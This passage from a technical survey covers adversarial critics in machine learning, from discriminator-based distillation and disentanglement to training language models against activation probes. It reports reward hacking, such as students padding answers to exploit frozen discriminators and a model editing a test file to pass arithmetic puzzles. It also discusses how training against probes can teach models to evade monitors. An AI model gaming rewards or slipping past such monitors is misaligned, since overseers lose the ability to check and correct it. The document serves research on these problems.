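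The discriminator didn't prevent this because the pattern was too faint to make the maps look unrealistic. Like an adversarial example, the pattern consists of tiny changes to an image that control another network's output. *High-Fidelity and Arbitrary Face Editing* (2021) tried to disrupt such patterns by flipping, recolouring, rotating and rescaling images during training, but the network still hid information. Adding random noise helped somewhat, but the resulting images lacked fine detail.

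An embedding with hundreds of dimensions can also carry a hidden signal, so vec2vec could have a low cycle loss without translating correctly. The accuracy test measures correctness directly by comparing each translation with the true embedding of the same text.

### Generative Adversarial Distillation

Distillation trains one model, the student, to imitate another, the teacher. Companies often sell access to a model's answers but not to its token probabilities, so the student is usually trained by supervised fine-tuning on the teacher's answers. Ye, Dong and colleagues (2025) introduce Generative Adversarial Distillation (GAD) in *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*. GAD adds a discriminator that lets the student learn from its own answers as well. Their teacher was GPT-5-Chat, and their students were open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters.

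The discriminator starts as a copy of the student with an extra output that gives a whole answer one score, D. Training has two stages. In the warm-up, the student learns to reproduce the teacher's answers to about 200,000 prompts while the discriminator learns to tell the two models' answers apart. The adversarial stage then repeats these steps:

1. The student writes eight answers to each prompt.
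2. The discriminator scores each answer, and the score serves as its reward.
3. Each reward is compared with the others for the same prompt: subtract the group's mean and divide by its standard deviation. If four answers score 0.2, 0.4, 0.4 and 1.0, the mean is 0.5 and the standard deviation 0.3, so the results are −1, −0.33, −0.33 and 1.67.
4. A policy-gradient update makes answers with positive results more likely and those with negative results less likely. A very small KL penalty limits the change.
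5. The discriminator takes a step to lower −log sigmoid(D(teacher's answer) − D(student's answer)).

The loss in step 5 is the relativistic loss of R3GAN, except that both answers respond to the same prompt. Replacing it with the ordinary GAN loss lowered the 3-billion-parameter student's score from 48.9 to 47.9. These scores come from GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that rated each answer against one of its own. A score of 50 means equal ratings.

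The largest student scored 50.0 before distillation, 50.6 after supervised fine-tuning and 52.1 after GAD. The teacher scored 51.7. Human raters also preferred the GAD student's answers to the fine-tuned student's in most comparisons.

Both the student and the discriminator need a warm-up before adversarial training. The 7-billion-parameter student scored 50.8 with the full method, 49.7 without its own warm-up and 49.0 without the discriminator's. Supervised fine-tuning alone scored 49.2, so adversarial training with an untrained discriminator gave no improvement. Without the student's warm-up, the discriminator distinguishes the student's answers from the teacher's too easily to give useful feedback. Using a larger discriminator lowered the 3-billion-parameter student's score by 1.1 points and the 7-billion-parameter student's by 0.3.

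Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond SFT-to-RL*, found a much larger effect in a model that answers questions about images. They trained the model against a discriminator after supervised fine-tuning and before reinforcement learning on questions with checkable answers. Final accuracy averaged 66.2% over seven benchmarks, but only 49.4% when they skipped the fine-tuning. Without it, the discriminator could trivially tell the model's answers from the target answers, and the model drifted toward degenerate outputs.

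### Frozen and updated discriminators

Ye and colleagues' central experiment compared GAD, which keeps updating its discriminator, with a version that used a frozen one. For the frozen version, they fine-tuned a student, trained a discriminator on its answers for two epochs, and then used that discriminator as a fixed reward. After about 300 steps, the student was exploiting the discriminator with answers of up to 1,300 tokens, while the teacher's answers averaged 329 tokens on the main test set. With an updated discriminator, training stayed stable for thousands of steps. Frozen and updated probes on a model's activations show a similar contrast.

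A theorem from Ma, Lahrichi and colleagues (2026), in *Persistent Negatives for Adversarial Black-Box On-Policy Distillation*, helps explain the difference. Let τ(y) be the probability that the teacher gives answer y to some prompt, and q(y) the probability that the student does. Take two answers, a and b, one from each model. The odds that the teacher wrote a and the student wrote b are

τ(a)q(b) : τ(b)q(a).

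The best discriminator makes the difference between the two scores equal to the logarithm of these odds. Its score for any answer is therefore

r(y) = log[τ(y)/q(y)] + c,

where c is the same for every answer to the prompt. The constant has no effect on training, because step 3 subtracts the group's mean. The theorem assumes that there are finitely many possible answers, that both models give each of them some probability, and that the discriminator can represent any score.

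A frozen discriminator can fail to make the student match the teacher, even if it was perfect when its training stopped. Suppose the teacher gives a long answer 30% of the time and the student 10%. A perfect discriminator gives a reward of log(0.3/0.1) = 1.10 for a long answer and log(0.7/0.9) = −0.25 for a short one. If it is then frozen, long answers always get the higher reward, and ignoring the KL penalty, the student maximizes its reward by giving only long answers. If the discriminator keeps training instead, the reward for long answers falls as the student gives more of them. Both rewards are zero when the student reaches 30%, and above that short answers get the higher reward.

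Real discriminators also have to score answers unlike any they trained on. *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (2026) tested this with a simple discriminator that could use only an answer's length and its mix of five topics. When the discriminator was frozen, the model's answers kept getting longer and eventually outscored the experts' answers in more than 90% of comparisons. Refitting the discriminator during training suppressed this problem, but the paper doesn't claim that refitting prevents every kind of gaming. In robot control, a learned reward can likewise be unreliable far from the demonstrations. *Adversarial Dual On-Policy Distillation from Expressive Teacher* (Wan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) supplements the learned reward by training the robot to copy suggested actions in the states it visits.

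Updating the discriminator doesn't completely stop answers from getting longer. On the main test set used by Ye and colleagues, the three Qwen students averaged 322 to 345 tokens before training and 414 to 439 afterward, which doesn't fit well with their claim that GAD keeps the student's original distribution of lengths. They reported only checkpoints whose answers had an acceptable length, so other checkpoints may have been worse. *Revisiting On-policy Adversarial Black-Box Distillation* (2026) also found strong length inflation with the standard method. Its variant, which adjusts how the rewards within a group relate to one another, stayed closer to the teacher's length.

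### Style without substance, and missing modes

Length is the easiest feature to exploit, but a discriminator can reward any feature that separates the two sets of answers, whether or not it matters. Wang and colleagues' usual discriminator takes both the image and the answer as input. When they replaced it with one given only the text, the model learned the format and phrasing of good image descriptions, but the discriminator couldn't detect whether those descriptions were true. They call the result "parrot alignment". Average accuracy after the final stage was 62.3% with the text-only discriminator, 66.2% with the usual one, and 61.8% with none.

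A student can also match only part of the target. If the discriminator is always at its best, the student's average reward is, up to the constant,

Σ q(y) log[τ(y)/q(y)] = −KL(q‖τ),

and a plain policy-gradient step reduces KL(q‖τ). This divergence is large when the student gives answers that the teacher almost never gives, but it charges little for leaving out some of the teacher's answers. If the teacher uses two styles equally often and the student uses only one of them, KL(q‖τ) is log 2, or about 0.69. The opposite divergence, KL(τ‖q), is infinite in this case. Supervised fine-tuning minimizes KL(τ‖q), so it spreads the student's probability over everything the teacher does.

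Ye and colleagues illustrate the difference with a toy teacher whose distribution over ten possible outputs has several peaks, and a student whose distribution can have only one. Supervised fine-tuning spread the student's probability across all the outputs, while GAD concentrated it on a region the student could match. They regard this as an advantage, and it may well be one for a small student, since doing some of what the teacher does well can be better than doing all of it badly. But it's a disadvantage if the aim is variety, and scoring the quality of each answer separately won't show that variety has been lost.

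### Keeping old answers

Unlike a frozen discriminator, one that trains only on the student's latest answers can lose the ability to detect a fault that the student has stopped producing, and the student can then return to it. The same cycling may occur in adversarial erasure when an encoder brings back features that the adversary no longer uses.

Ma and colleagues keep a pool of 4,096 earlier comparisons, enough for 16 training steps, and draw half of each discriminator batch from it. The student still learns only from fresh answers. By their theorem, the best reward then compares the teacher with a mixture of the student's current and earlier answers. In their example, the teacher gives answer A 80% of the time, the current student gives it 20% of the time, and the student's answers in the pool are A 50% of the time. With fresh answers alone, the best reward for A exceeds that for B by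 log 16, or 2.77. With the pool, the gap falls to 2.01, so the discriminator still favours A but reacts less strongly to the latest version of the student.

The pool also makes the reward slightly out of date. Ma and colleagues prove that the pool reduces the reward's error only if it removes more variance than the square of the bias it adds. In practice it seems to help. With two students, three judge models and four sets of prompts, the pool beat standard GAD in all 24 comparisons, by 1.0 to 2.0 points on average. These comparisons share prompts and models, so they aren't independent. In the run for which they report the discriminator's accuracy, that accuracy fell below chance once with the pool and six times with standard GAD.

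### Combining a discriminator with a verifier

Some properties don't need a discriminator. A program can test whether code works or an equation holds, but it can't easily test whether the code resembles what a person would write. *Right in the Right Way* therefore combines a verifier, which checks correctness, with a discriminator trained on human or other reference answers. The reward is

(1 if the verifier accepts the answer, otherwise 0) × D,

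where D is the discriminator's probability that the answer is a reference answer. A wrong answer earns nothing, however human it looks. The choice of D matters here. With log-odds instead, a correct answer with D = 0.2 would earn −1.39, less than a wrong answer.

Four measures keep the discriminator useful:

- It trains alone for the first 20 steps.
- It sees only the model's answers that pass the verifier. Otherwise it could separate the two groups by spotting mistakes, which the verifier already does.
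- It uses two replay buffers. Half of the model's answers in each batch come from the most recent ones that passed, and half come from a random sample of all those that have passed so far.
- It stops updating while its accuracy on the model's latest answers is 80% or higher.

On a bug-fixing task, the method raised accuracy from 50% to 65% while keeping edits about as small as those in human fixes. Reinforcement learning with the verifier alone reached similar accuracy but tended to rewrite whole programs.

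The discriminator's input also affects training. When the discriminator was given full stories, it relied heavily on their length, and the length of the model's stories swung widely during training. Giving it short descriptions of plot, style and tone instead made training more stable and raised the verifier's reward. The descriptions have to include the properties that matter, because the discriminator can't enforce anything they leave out.

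A third task tested whether a discriminator could compensate for a faulty verifier. The model had to solve arithmetic puzzles, but it could also pass by editing the test file. With the verifier alone, the model soon learned to cheat, and even with the strongest KL penalty it cheated in more than 96% of cases. With the discriminator, cheating rose briefly around step 30, becoming so common that the discriminator could use it to recognize the model's answers. Cheating then fell to about 1%, while true accuracy rose from 20% to 60%. When *Right in the Right Way* added the verifier and discriminator rewards instead of multiplying them, a cheating answer still earned the verifier's full point, and the method worked much less well.

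### What a perfect match would bring

In the puzzle task, 10% of the reference answers also cheated. A model that matched them perfectly would cheat 10% of the time, so the 1% result was better than a perfect match would have produced. The discriminator had no information that cheating was wrong. It penalized cheating because the model cheated more often than the reference answers, and a perfect discriminator would have rewarded cheating once the model's rate fell below 10%.

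A model that matched any target distribution exactly would also reproduce its flaws. A student, for example, would make mistakes as often as its teacher, and would copy the teacher's biases and evasions along with its knowledge. A high score from the teacher doesn't show that an answer is good either. *Gains and Collapse in On-Policy Distillation* (2026) studied a related method that rewards answers using the teacher's own probabilities, without a discriminator. In one setting, the answers with the highest rewards were long, repetitive and almost never correct, but in another, higher rewards went with better answers.

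Matching good answers closely may not make a model more accurate. In Wang and colleagues' experiment, the adversarial stage brought the 4-billion-parameter model's reasoning and image descriptions much closer to the reference answers, but average accuracy rose only from 56.8% to 57.2%. The benefit appeared after reinforcement learning with a verifier, when accuracy reached 66.2% with the adversarial stage and 61.8% without it. A discriminator is therefore best suited to properties that the target reliably has and that no program can check. Known faults should be removed from the target data before training, because the discriminator will otherwise push the model to reproduce them.

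## Making features, skills or models differ from one another

A second network can also push the units of one representation, the behaviours of one agent or the predictions of several models to differ from one another. This requires a measure of difference, and most measures also count differences that don't matter.

### Units that don't predict one another

Predictability minimization gives each unit y_i of a code its own predictor P_i, which reads all the other units. Schmidhuber (1992), in *Learning Factorial Codes by Predictability Minimization*, trains both sides on the same quantity:

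V = ½ Σ (P_i − y_i)²

The sum runs over all units and input patterns. The predictors lower V, and the network that computes the code raises it. As with gradient reversal, one backward pass is enough for both.

The best predictor outputs the average of y_i given the other units, so V measures how much each unit still varies once the others are known. Suppose every unit outputs 0 or 1. A unit that copies another has no remaining variance, and neither does a unit that always outputs 0. A unit that outputs 1 half the time, independently of the others, has a variance of 0.25, the highest possible. Raising V therefore discourages both redundant and constant units. Schmidhuber conjectured that V is highest for a code with independent binary units whenever such a code exists, but justified this only for special cases.

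As in concept erasure, a linear critic cannot detect nonlinear redundancy, such as a third unit that is 1 exactly when the first two differ. Schmidhuber got better results from predictors with a hidden layer.

Training can also stop at a code that is nearly as good as the best one. In one example with two units, V was 2 for an independent code and 1.9 for a code with dependent units. Another experiment used 16 equally common inputs and four units. Training the predictors for five passes between updates of the code produced an independent code in 1 of 10 runs. Updating the predictors and the code together, with the predictors learning ten times faster, did so in 9 of 10. The two versions also received the inputs in different formats, so the update schedule may not explain the difference.

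### Estimating dependence with a discriminator

FactorVAE uses one discriminator instead of a predictor for each unit. Kim and Mnih (2018), in *Disentangling by Factorising*, attach it to a variational autoencoder (VAE), whose encoder turns an input x into a mean and a variance for each unit. The model samples a code z from these, and a decoder rebuilds the input from z. The loss is

reconstruction error + KL(q(z|x)‖p(z)) + γ × TC(z).

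Here q(z|x) is the encoder's distribution over codes z for one input x, and p(z) is a standard normal distribution with independent units. TC is the total correlation, the KL divergence from the distribution of codes across the data set to the distribution they would have if each unit kept its own distribution but varied independently. It is zero exactly when the units are independent.

Making units independent is thus another problem of matching distributions, with a discriminator trained to distinguish actual codes from codes whose units are independent. The actual codes come from encoding a batch of inputs, and shuffling each unit's values separately across the batch makes the units approximately independent. If D(z) is the discriminator's probability that z is an unshuffled code, the average of log[D(z)/(1 − D(z))] over unshuffled codes estimates the total correlation (TC).

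Suppose two units are each +1 or −1 and always agree. After shuffling, they agree only half the time, so matching signs are twice as common before shuffling as after. The best discriminator therefore gives a code with matching signs a 2/3 probability of being unshuffled, and the estimate is log 2, or 0.69. The estimate is only as good as the discriminator, and *Revisiting Factorizing Aggregated Posterior in Learning Disentangled Representations* (2020) warns that the discriminator can overfit.

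Kim and Mnih found training stable with batches of 64 and codes of 10 units. A strong discriminator is hard to train against when the two distributions it compares barely overlap, as is often the case with real and generated images, but shuffled and unshuffled codes do overlap. At the same reconstruction quality, FactorVAE's units corresponded better to the true factors behind the images than those of β-VAE, an earlier method that puts extra weight on the middle term of the loss. That term also penalizes the information the code carries about the input, so β-VAE loses detail. A low TC alone doesn't show that a code is good, since a code that ignores the input has a TC of zero.

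### Independent features need not be meaningful

Even a code that keeps all the information and has independent units can mix up the factors people care about. Suppose an object's size s and brightness b are independent standard normal variables. Then (s + b)/√2 and (s − b)/√2 are also independent and standard normal. A code with units s and b and a code with these two mixtures as units both have a TC of zero, and a decoder can recover the object equally well from either. But each unit of the second code changes with both size and brightness. Binary codes have the same ambiguity. If two units are independent fair coin flips, then the first unit and a unit that records whether the two agree are also independent fair coin flips.

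*Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello, Bauer and colleagues, 2018) proves that, for any set of two or more independent factors with a density, there are infinitely many invertible ways to mix them so that every new unit depends on every factor, yet the distribution stays the same. Unlabeled data therefore can't show which version is right. The theorem still allows a method to succeed if its built-in biases happen to suit the data.

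Locatello and colleagues trained more than 12,000 models, using six methods on seven data sets. The choice of method explained only 37% of the variance in how well the units matched the true factors. Method and regularization strength together explained 59%, and the random seed accounted for the rest. They found no reliable way to tell good runs from bad ones without labels. Settings chosen on one data set and measure matched or beat a random choice only 55% of the time when tested on another data set and measure.

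They also found a mismatch between what these methods regularize and what people use. FactorVAE's discriminator receives sampled codes, but people usually take the encoder's mean as the representation. With stronger regularization, the total correlation (TC) of the samples generally fell while that of the means rose. The one exception was a method that directly penalizes covariance between the means. Noise can produce such a gap. Suppose two means each have a variance of 0.1 and a correlation of 0.9, and sampling adds independent noise with a variance of 0.9. The samples then have a correlation of only 0.09. For two jointly normal units with correlation ρ, TC is −½ log(1 − ρ²), which gives 0.004 for the samples and 0.83 for the means. To avoid this mismatch, a critic should be given the same representation that people will later use.

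### Regularizing sparse autoencoders

Sparse autoencoders are now a common way to find interpretable features in language models. They turn a network's activations x into a much longer vector h in which most units are zero, then rebuild x from h. The standard loss is

‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖h‖₁

where x̂ is the reconstruction and ‖h‖₁ is the sum of the absolute activations. Recent work such as *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) and *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) still describes the loss as reconstruction plus a sparsity term. A popular variant, Top-k, keeps only the k largest activations for each input and sets the others to zero.

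In *Beyond the Hard Budget*, Jacquier, Vakalopoulou and Hosseini (2026) add a fixed penalty to Top-k. One version shrinks activations that fall just outside the top k. The other penalizes the sum of the activations divided by their Euclidean length, which is 2 for four equal activations and 1 if only one is nonzero. They measured how similar a unit's most strongly activating images are to one another. The first penalty raised this score from 0.19 to 0.29 for one image model but only from 0.586 to 0.594 for another, with almost no change in reconstruction.

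Masking changes the training data instead of the loss. A sparse autoencoder can use fewer activations by merging features that often occur together, so that a unit for words starting with S ends up covering only short words starting with S. *Improving Robustness in Sparse Autoencoders via Masked Regularization* (Narayanaswamy, Thopalli and colleagues, 2026) randomly replaced 30% of the tokens with "..." to break up these co-occurrences. At the strictest sparsity level, a score for avoiding such merging rose from 90.8 to 94.6 on the language model Gemma-2-2B. Probes trained on the features also did better on unfamiliar data, but still worse than probes trained on the raw activations.

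None of these methods trains a second network, and there seem to be no recent sparse autoencoders trained against an adversary. Independence may also be the wrong goal for their features. A feature for dogs and a feature for animals should depend on each other, and a critic that penalized that dependence would distort at least one of them. Labels address the identifiability problem more directly. *Supervised sparse auto-encoders for interpretable and compositional representations* (El Harzli, Wallner and colleagues, 2026) supervises the features because those learned without labels often don't match human concepts.

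### Skills that a discriminator can recognize

The second network can also be a partner. In *Diversity is All You Need* (Eysenbach, Gupta and colleagues, 2018), a simulated robot learns several skills without any reward for a task. The method, DIAYN, draws a skill number z at the start of each episode, and the agent acts according to z throughout. A discriminator q(z|s) guesses the skill from the current state s, and the agent's reward is

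log q(z|s) − log p(z)

where p(z) is the probability of drawing that skill. With four equally likely skills, the reward is zero when the discriminator has no idea and log 4, or 1.39, when it is certain and correct.

Training rewards both networks when the discriminator guesses correctly, which avoids the rotation that makes adversarial training unstable. If both parameters of the Dirac-GAN raised the objective, the eigenvalues would be ±0.5 instead of ±0.5i, so a small difference would grow steadily rather than circling. Eysenbach and colleagues found that the random seed had little effect on the skills. The critic's error also matters less here than in erasure, because the average reward is a lower bound on the mutual information between skills and states, which training aims to raise.

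But high mutual information doesn't make the skills usefully different. Suppose four skills keep the robot still and differ only in the angle of one joint, which they hold at 10.0, 10.1, 10.2 and 10.3 degrees. A discriminator that reads the exact angle always identifies the skill, so the agent already earns the maximum reward of 1.39, and learning to walk, jump and flip wouldn't increase it.

Eysenbach and colleagues point out this weakness and add a reward for random actions within each skill. If this randomness makes the joint angle vary by several degrees, the four skills have to move further apart to remain recognizable. The resulting skills included running, hopping and backflips, and some solved standard benchmark tasks. The extra term sets how large the differences must be without specifying their kind, so walking in four directions can satisfy it as well as four ways of moving. *Intrinsic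 Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that DIAYN also discourages different skills from ending in the same state, which is a drawback if the aim is to find several ways to reach one goal.

### Models that fit the same labels but disagree

Sometimes the training labels fit more than one rule. Suppose every labelled cow stands on grass and every labelled camel stands on sand. A classifier can get every label right by looking only at the background. Lee, Yao and Finn (2022), in *Diversify and Disambiguate*, train several classifiers that rely on different features and then choose one. Their method, DivDis, uses one network with several output layers, or heads. It needs unlabelled pictures in which the cue and the label don't always coincide. The loss is

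Σ label loss of head i + λ₁ Σ I(ŷ_i; ŷ_j) + λ₂ Σ KL(p(ŷ_i)‖p(y)).

The first term makes every head fit the labelled pictures. The second penalizes mutual information between the predictions ŷ_i and ŷ_j of each pair of heads on the unlabelled pictures. The third keeps each head's mix of predictions close to an expected mix p(y).

Suppose the unlabelled pictures contain equal numbers of cows on grass, cows on sand, camels on grass and camels on sand. If the first head recognizes the animal, the second head could do any of the following:

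| Second head | Agreement with the first | Mutual information | Penalty for its mix of predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognizes the animal too | 100% | 0.69 | 0 |
| Always says the opposite | 0% | 0.69 | 0 |
| Recognizes the background | 50% | 0 | 0 |
| Always says "cow" | 50% | 0 | 0.69 |

Only the background classifier avoids both penalties. A classifier that always predicts the opposite of another disagrees with it as much as possible but uses the same feature, so Lee and colleagues penalize mutual information instead of rewarding disagreement directly.

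DivDis chooses a head by getting labels for the pictures where the heads disagree most. Labeling one cow on sand is enough, whereas labeling a cow on grass wouldn't help because the heads agree on it. A single model's uncertainty is a poor guide to which labels to request. *Active Learning of Robust Models* (2026) explains that a model that has learned the misleading cue can be confident in exactly the cases it gets wrong.

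DivDis trains its heads to differ from one another without a separate critic. Their mutual information can be computed directly from a small table of predictions.

Lee and colleagues tested DivDis on the water bird and land bird photographs, after removing every training picture in which the bird and background didn't match. Accuracy on the worst combination of bird and background was 82.4%, compared with 36.0% for two independently trained models with the same selection step. On tumour images from a new hospital, DivDis reached 90.4% and the gradient reversal method of Ganin and colleagues reached 68.4%, though DivDis also used a few labels to choose its head. The results were weaker on celebrity photographs in which the cue only partly matched the label. DivDis reached 55.0% on the worst group, while the best alternative reached 81.1% if group labels were available for tuning and 40.6%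 if they weren't.

### When disagreement finds the right feature

*Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification* (Benoit, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) compared DivDis with D-BAT, a method from *Agree to Disagree* that rewards disagreement directly. The comparison assumes that the selection step always picks the best head, so any failure comes from training.

The best method depended on how often the cue was right in the unlabelled data. DivDis worked best when the cue was right half the time, and D-BAT when it was never right. In the cows and camels example, if all unlabelled cows stand on sand and all unlabelled camels on grass, the animal and background heads always disagree. Their mutual information is 0.69, so DivDis penalizes this correct pair as heavily as two identical heads, while D-BAT rewards it. If all four combinations are equally common, D-BAT pushes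 the second head to disagree with the background head on every picture, but the correct head does so only half the time. Away from its best ratio, a method could lose up to 30 percentage points, and changing the weight of the disagreement term or the number of heads didn't make up for this.

Accuracy also depended on the pretrained model. It fell by 10 to 20 points between the best choice and the second best, and the best choice differed between data sets. A model's accuracy on ImageNet didn't predict how well it would do. Using up to five heads instead of two didn't close the gap.

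Benoit and colleagues also prove that disagreement alone doesn't guarantee success. For n unlabelled examples with two possible labels, there are sets of 2n − 1 classifiers in which every pair agrees on at most half the examples, yet none beats chance. DivDis finds useful features because pretrained networks are more likely to learn some rules than others, so its success depends on whether the right rule is among those they tend to learn. In one D-BAT experiment, a simple network reached 89% and a convolutional network 57% with one set of unlabelled data. With another set, they reached 55% and 77% respectively.

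### Reward models and probes

*Probing the Probes* (2025) shows that linear probes, like the concept classifiers Kumar and colleagues studied, can be accurate while relying heavily on features that merely correlate with the concept. DivDis is meant to solve this problem, but disagreement objectives seem to have rarely been applied directly to probes or reward models. *ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement* (Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues, 2025) continues the general line of work on cues that match the label in all training data. *Beyond Uncertainty* (2026) uses disagreement among several solvers for a different purpose, to reward a model that writes practice questions.

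*Selective Tie Learning* (2026) trains on selected ties in preference data, pairs in which neither option is better, to reduce reliance on a misleading cue. When the cue pointed the wrong way in testing, training on selected ties gave higher accuracy than training on a larger number of randomly chosen ones.

DivDis could train a reward model much as it trains an image classifier. If the better answer is also the longer one in every labelled comparison, one head might learn quality and another length. Labelling a few comparisons on which the heads disagree would then show which head to keep. Going by Benoit and colleagues' results, this would work best if the longer answer were the better one in about half of the unlabelled comparisons, but that proportion is hard to check without labels.

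## Penalizing a language model through a probe of its activations

A probe that detects harmful or dishonest text can become part of a language model's loss, with the gradient flowing back through the probe into the model. Many people in AI safety object to this because probes are also one of the few ways to check what a model is doing internally.

### The argument against it

The best-known version is an item in the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *AGI Ruin*, Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2022 list of reasons to expect advanced AI to be lethal. Yudkowsky argues that training against a detector of unaligned thoughts produces partly more aligned thoughts and partly unaligned thoughts that are harder to detect. In 2025, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz called such training "the most forbidden technique". He argued that developers should train only on a model's outputs, never on the tools they use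 to inspect how it produced them, because they need those tools to detect misbehavior. Byrnes (2026), in *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training*, quotes both arguments and accepts them for ordinary language models, but defends a brain-like design in which the detector's score doesn't directly change the representations it reads.

If a developer trains a model until a lie detector stops flagging it, the absence of flags is no longer good evidence that the model is honest, because a model that had learned to evade the detector would not be flagged either.

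The argument assumes that bad behaviour can persist in a form the detector misses, and that training produces that form about as easily as it produces better behaviour. It also assumes that the change defeats detectors that nobody trained against, since otherwise an auditor could fit a new one. Finally, it assumes that auditors need these detectors, which isn't obvious while the detectors are still unreliable.

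Researchers have trained models that evade monitors of their activations, so it is well established that bad behaviour can persist undetected. It is less clear how easily ordinary training produces this result. *The Future of Aligning Deep Learning systems* (2026) points out that Yudkowsky's "partially" does not specify the proportions, and that some ways of training on a detector may reduce misalignment much faster than they reduce detectability. But the essay expects a gradient through a linear probe to do badly, because a behaviour such as cheating on tests involves circuits all over the model, while the probe reads a single direction. Training can evade the probe by rotating a representation slightly, which is much easier than changing many circuits.

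### Frozen, updated and retrained probes

*Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability*, from September 2026, tested this on three open models. Two of them complied with most harmful requests: Mistral 7B Instruct, which has no built-in moderation, and a version of Llama 3 8B Instruct without its usual tendency to refuse. The third, Qwen3-14B, often contradicted its own stated beliefs under pressure. Training against harmfulness worked like this:

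1. Fit a probe to the activations at layer 19 for 750 harmful and 750 harmless answers from BeaverTails, a labelled collection. Every token gets the label of its whole answer.
2. Let the model answer eight harmful and eight harmless prompts. This makes the training on-policy, meaning that the model learns from its own current answers.
3. Score every token of these answers and take one gradient step on the model, with the probe held fixed.
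4. Refit the probe to the changed model and return to step 2.

The experiments ran for 50 such rounds. The model's loss is

average over tokens of Σ max(0, 1 + z_k) + β × KL penalty

where z_k is the score from probe k and a positive score means "harmful". With a single probe, a token that scores 2 adds 3 to the sum, a token that scores −0.5 adds 0.5, and a token at −1 or below adds nothing. This is a hinge loss, which stops pushing once a token is on the harmless side with some room to spare. Cross-entropy, which never quite stops pushing, gave very similar results. The KL penalty covers only answers to ordinary, harmless requests, so it doesn't directly limit how answers to harmful requests can change.

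Some runs used 16 probes instead of one. A token counts as harmful if any probe flags it, so the harmless region is the space inside all 16 boundaries. During fitting, harmless tokens have to lie inside every boundary, while only the probe assigned to a harmful token has to flag it. A nonlinear version first passes the activations through a small ReLU layer, which lets the boundaries curve.

The main comparison was between three ways of handling step 4. A frozen probe skips it. An updated probe continues training from its current weights, for 2,000 training steps for a single probe and 500 for a group. A retrained probe is trained from scratch after every change to the model. Unlike a GAN's discriminator, a linear probe takes so little compute to fit that it can come close to its optimum every time.

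Each refit trains the probe on the changed model's activations for the same labelled answers. The probe therefore tracks changes in how the model represents harmfulness, but unlike a GAN's discriminator, it never trains on the model's new answers.

### Harmfulness and honesty after training

With frozen probes, the probe loss went to zero, but harmfulness on 100 test prompts stayed above 0.40 for both models and every type of probe. StrongREJECT measured harmfulness by automatically scoring how much usable help an answer gives, from 0 to 1. The table shows scores on 40 other prompts that were not used to choose each run's best checkpoint. In the attack columns, the model had to continue from an opening that already agreed to help. The groups are nonlinear. DPO is a standard method that trains on pairs of better and worse answers.

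| Training | Mistral | Mistral, attack | Llama | Llama, attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.73 | 0.77 | 0.76 | 0.72 |
| DPO, 750 pairs | 0.15 | 0.66 | 0.52 | 0.73 |
| One probe, frozen | 0.61 | 0.60 | 0.53 | 0.41 |
| One probe, updated | 0.06 | 0.03 | 0.22 | 0.14 |
| One probe, retrained | 0.09 | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.16 |
| 16 probes, frozen | 0.67 | 0.60 | 0.63 | 0.64 |
| 16 probes, updated | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.07 |
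| 16 probes, retrained | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.27 |

Refitting the probe makes by far the largest difference. Whether refitting continues from the old weights or starts afresh matters much less, and so does the number of probes. On Mistral, groups of 1 to 64 probes gave largely overlapping trade-offs between harmfulness and general ability. Small differences in the table mean little, because the paper reports two scores on the same 40 prompts, 0.22 and 0.35, for the Llama model trained against one updated probe.

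The honesty experiment ran for 30 rounds and used probes at 16 layers of Qwen3-14B, fitted using examples in which a model had followed instructions to deceive. The MASK test measures whether a model under pressure contradicts the belief it gave in a neutral setting. The share of honest answers rose from 0.47 to 0.63 with one updated probe, 0.70 with a group of nonlinear probes and 0.75 with a group of linear ones. When asked for an article proving that Tyrannosaurus rex never existed, the original model invented whistleblowers, while the trained model replied that the fossils are real.

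These honesty scores are probably somewhat too high, because each comes from the best of up to 30 checkpoints, chosen on the same 100 questions used for the reported score. With 100 questions, each score has a standard error of about 0.05, so the ranking of the three kinds of probe is also uncertain.

### Why a fixed boundary is cheap to cross

Suppose a frozen probe gives every harmful token a score of 2 and every harmless one −2. If training adds the same vector to all activations and this lowers every score by 3, the harmful tokens score −1, the harmless ones score −5, and the loss is zero. The two groups are as far apart as before, and the later layers can easily correct for a constant shift, so the text doesn't have to change. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* reports this kind of drift. The harmful group crossed the boundary within the first few steps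 but remained separable from the harmless group.

Refitting the probe cancels the shift by putting the boundary midway between the groups again, so the harmful tokens go back to a score of 2. The loss now stays high until the activations for the model's own answers resemble those for harmless text. The layers above the probe choose the next token from these activations, which is probably why the answers themselves change.

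The hinge loss also sets a weaker requirement than adversarial concept erasure, which aims to make the two groups indistinguishable. It only requires the model's own answers to fall on the harmless side of the probe's boundary. Making the labelled harmful answers look harmless does not lower the loss, so the concept can remain readable from the activations even if training succeeds completely.

A uniform shift can't be the full explanation, however. Lowering every score by the same amount doesn't change how a probe ranks examples, so it leaves the AUROC unchanged. Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026) repeated the harmfulness experiment at the interpretability company Goodfire in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*. The original probe's AUROC fell from 0.87 to between 0.58 and 0.64 within 50 updates, whether training used a fixed probe or a refitted one. The original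 probe's direction had therefore lost most of its ability to rank harmful answers above harmless ones.

### What replaced the harmful answers

The probe loss doesn't specify what a good answer looks like, and explicit refusals made up at most 1% of answers to harmful prompts at the selected checkpoints of the updated runs. Some answers reinterpreted the request. When asked for a tutorial on making a bomb, Llama gave a recipe for chicken fajitas, which it called a "bomb dish". Others looked compliant but contained placeholders or calls to functions that don't exist. Many, especially from Mistral, were broken text, such as a numbered list containing only the numbers.

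StrongREJECT gives all of these low scores, so part of the improvement comes from the model losing the ability to write coherently about such requests. That may be acceptable when someone asks how to build a weapon, but it is confusing for a user with an innocent question on a related subject. The damage didn't spread to clearly safe prompts; the models refused at most 6% of the 250 in a standard test. In the honesty runs, the answers stayed coherent and on topic.

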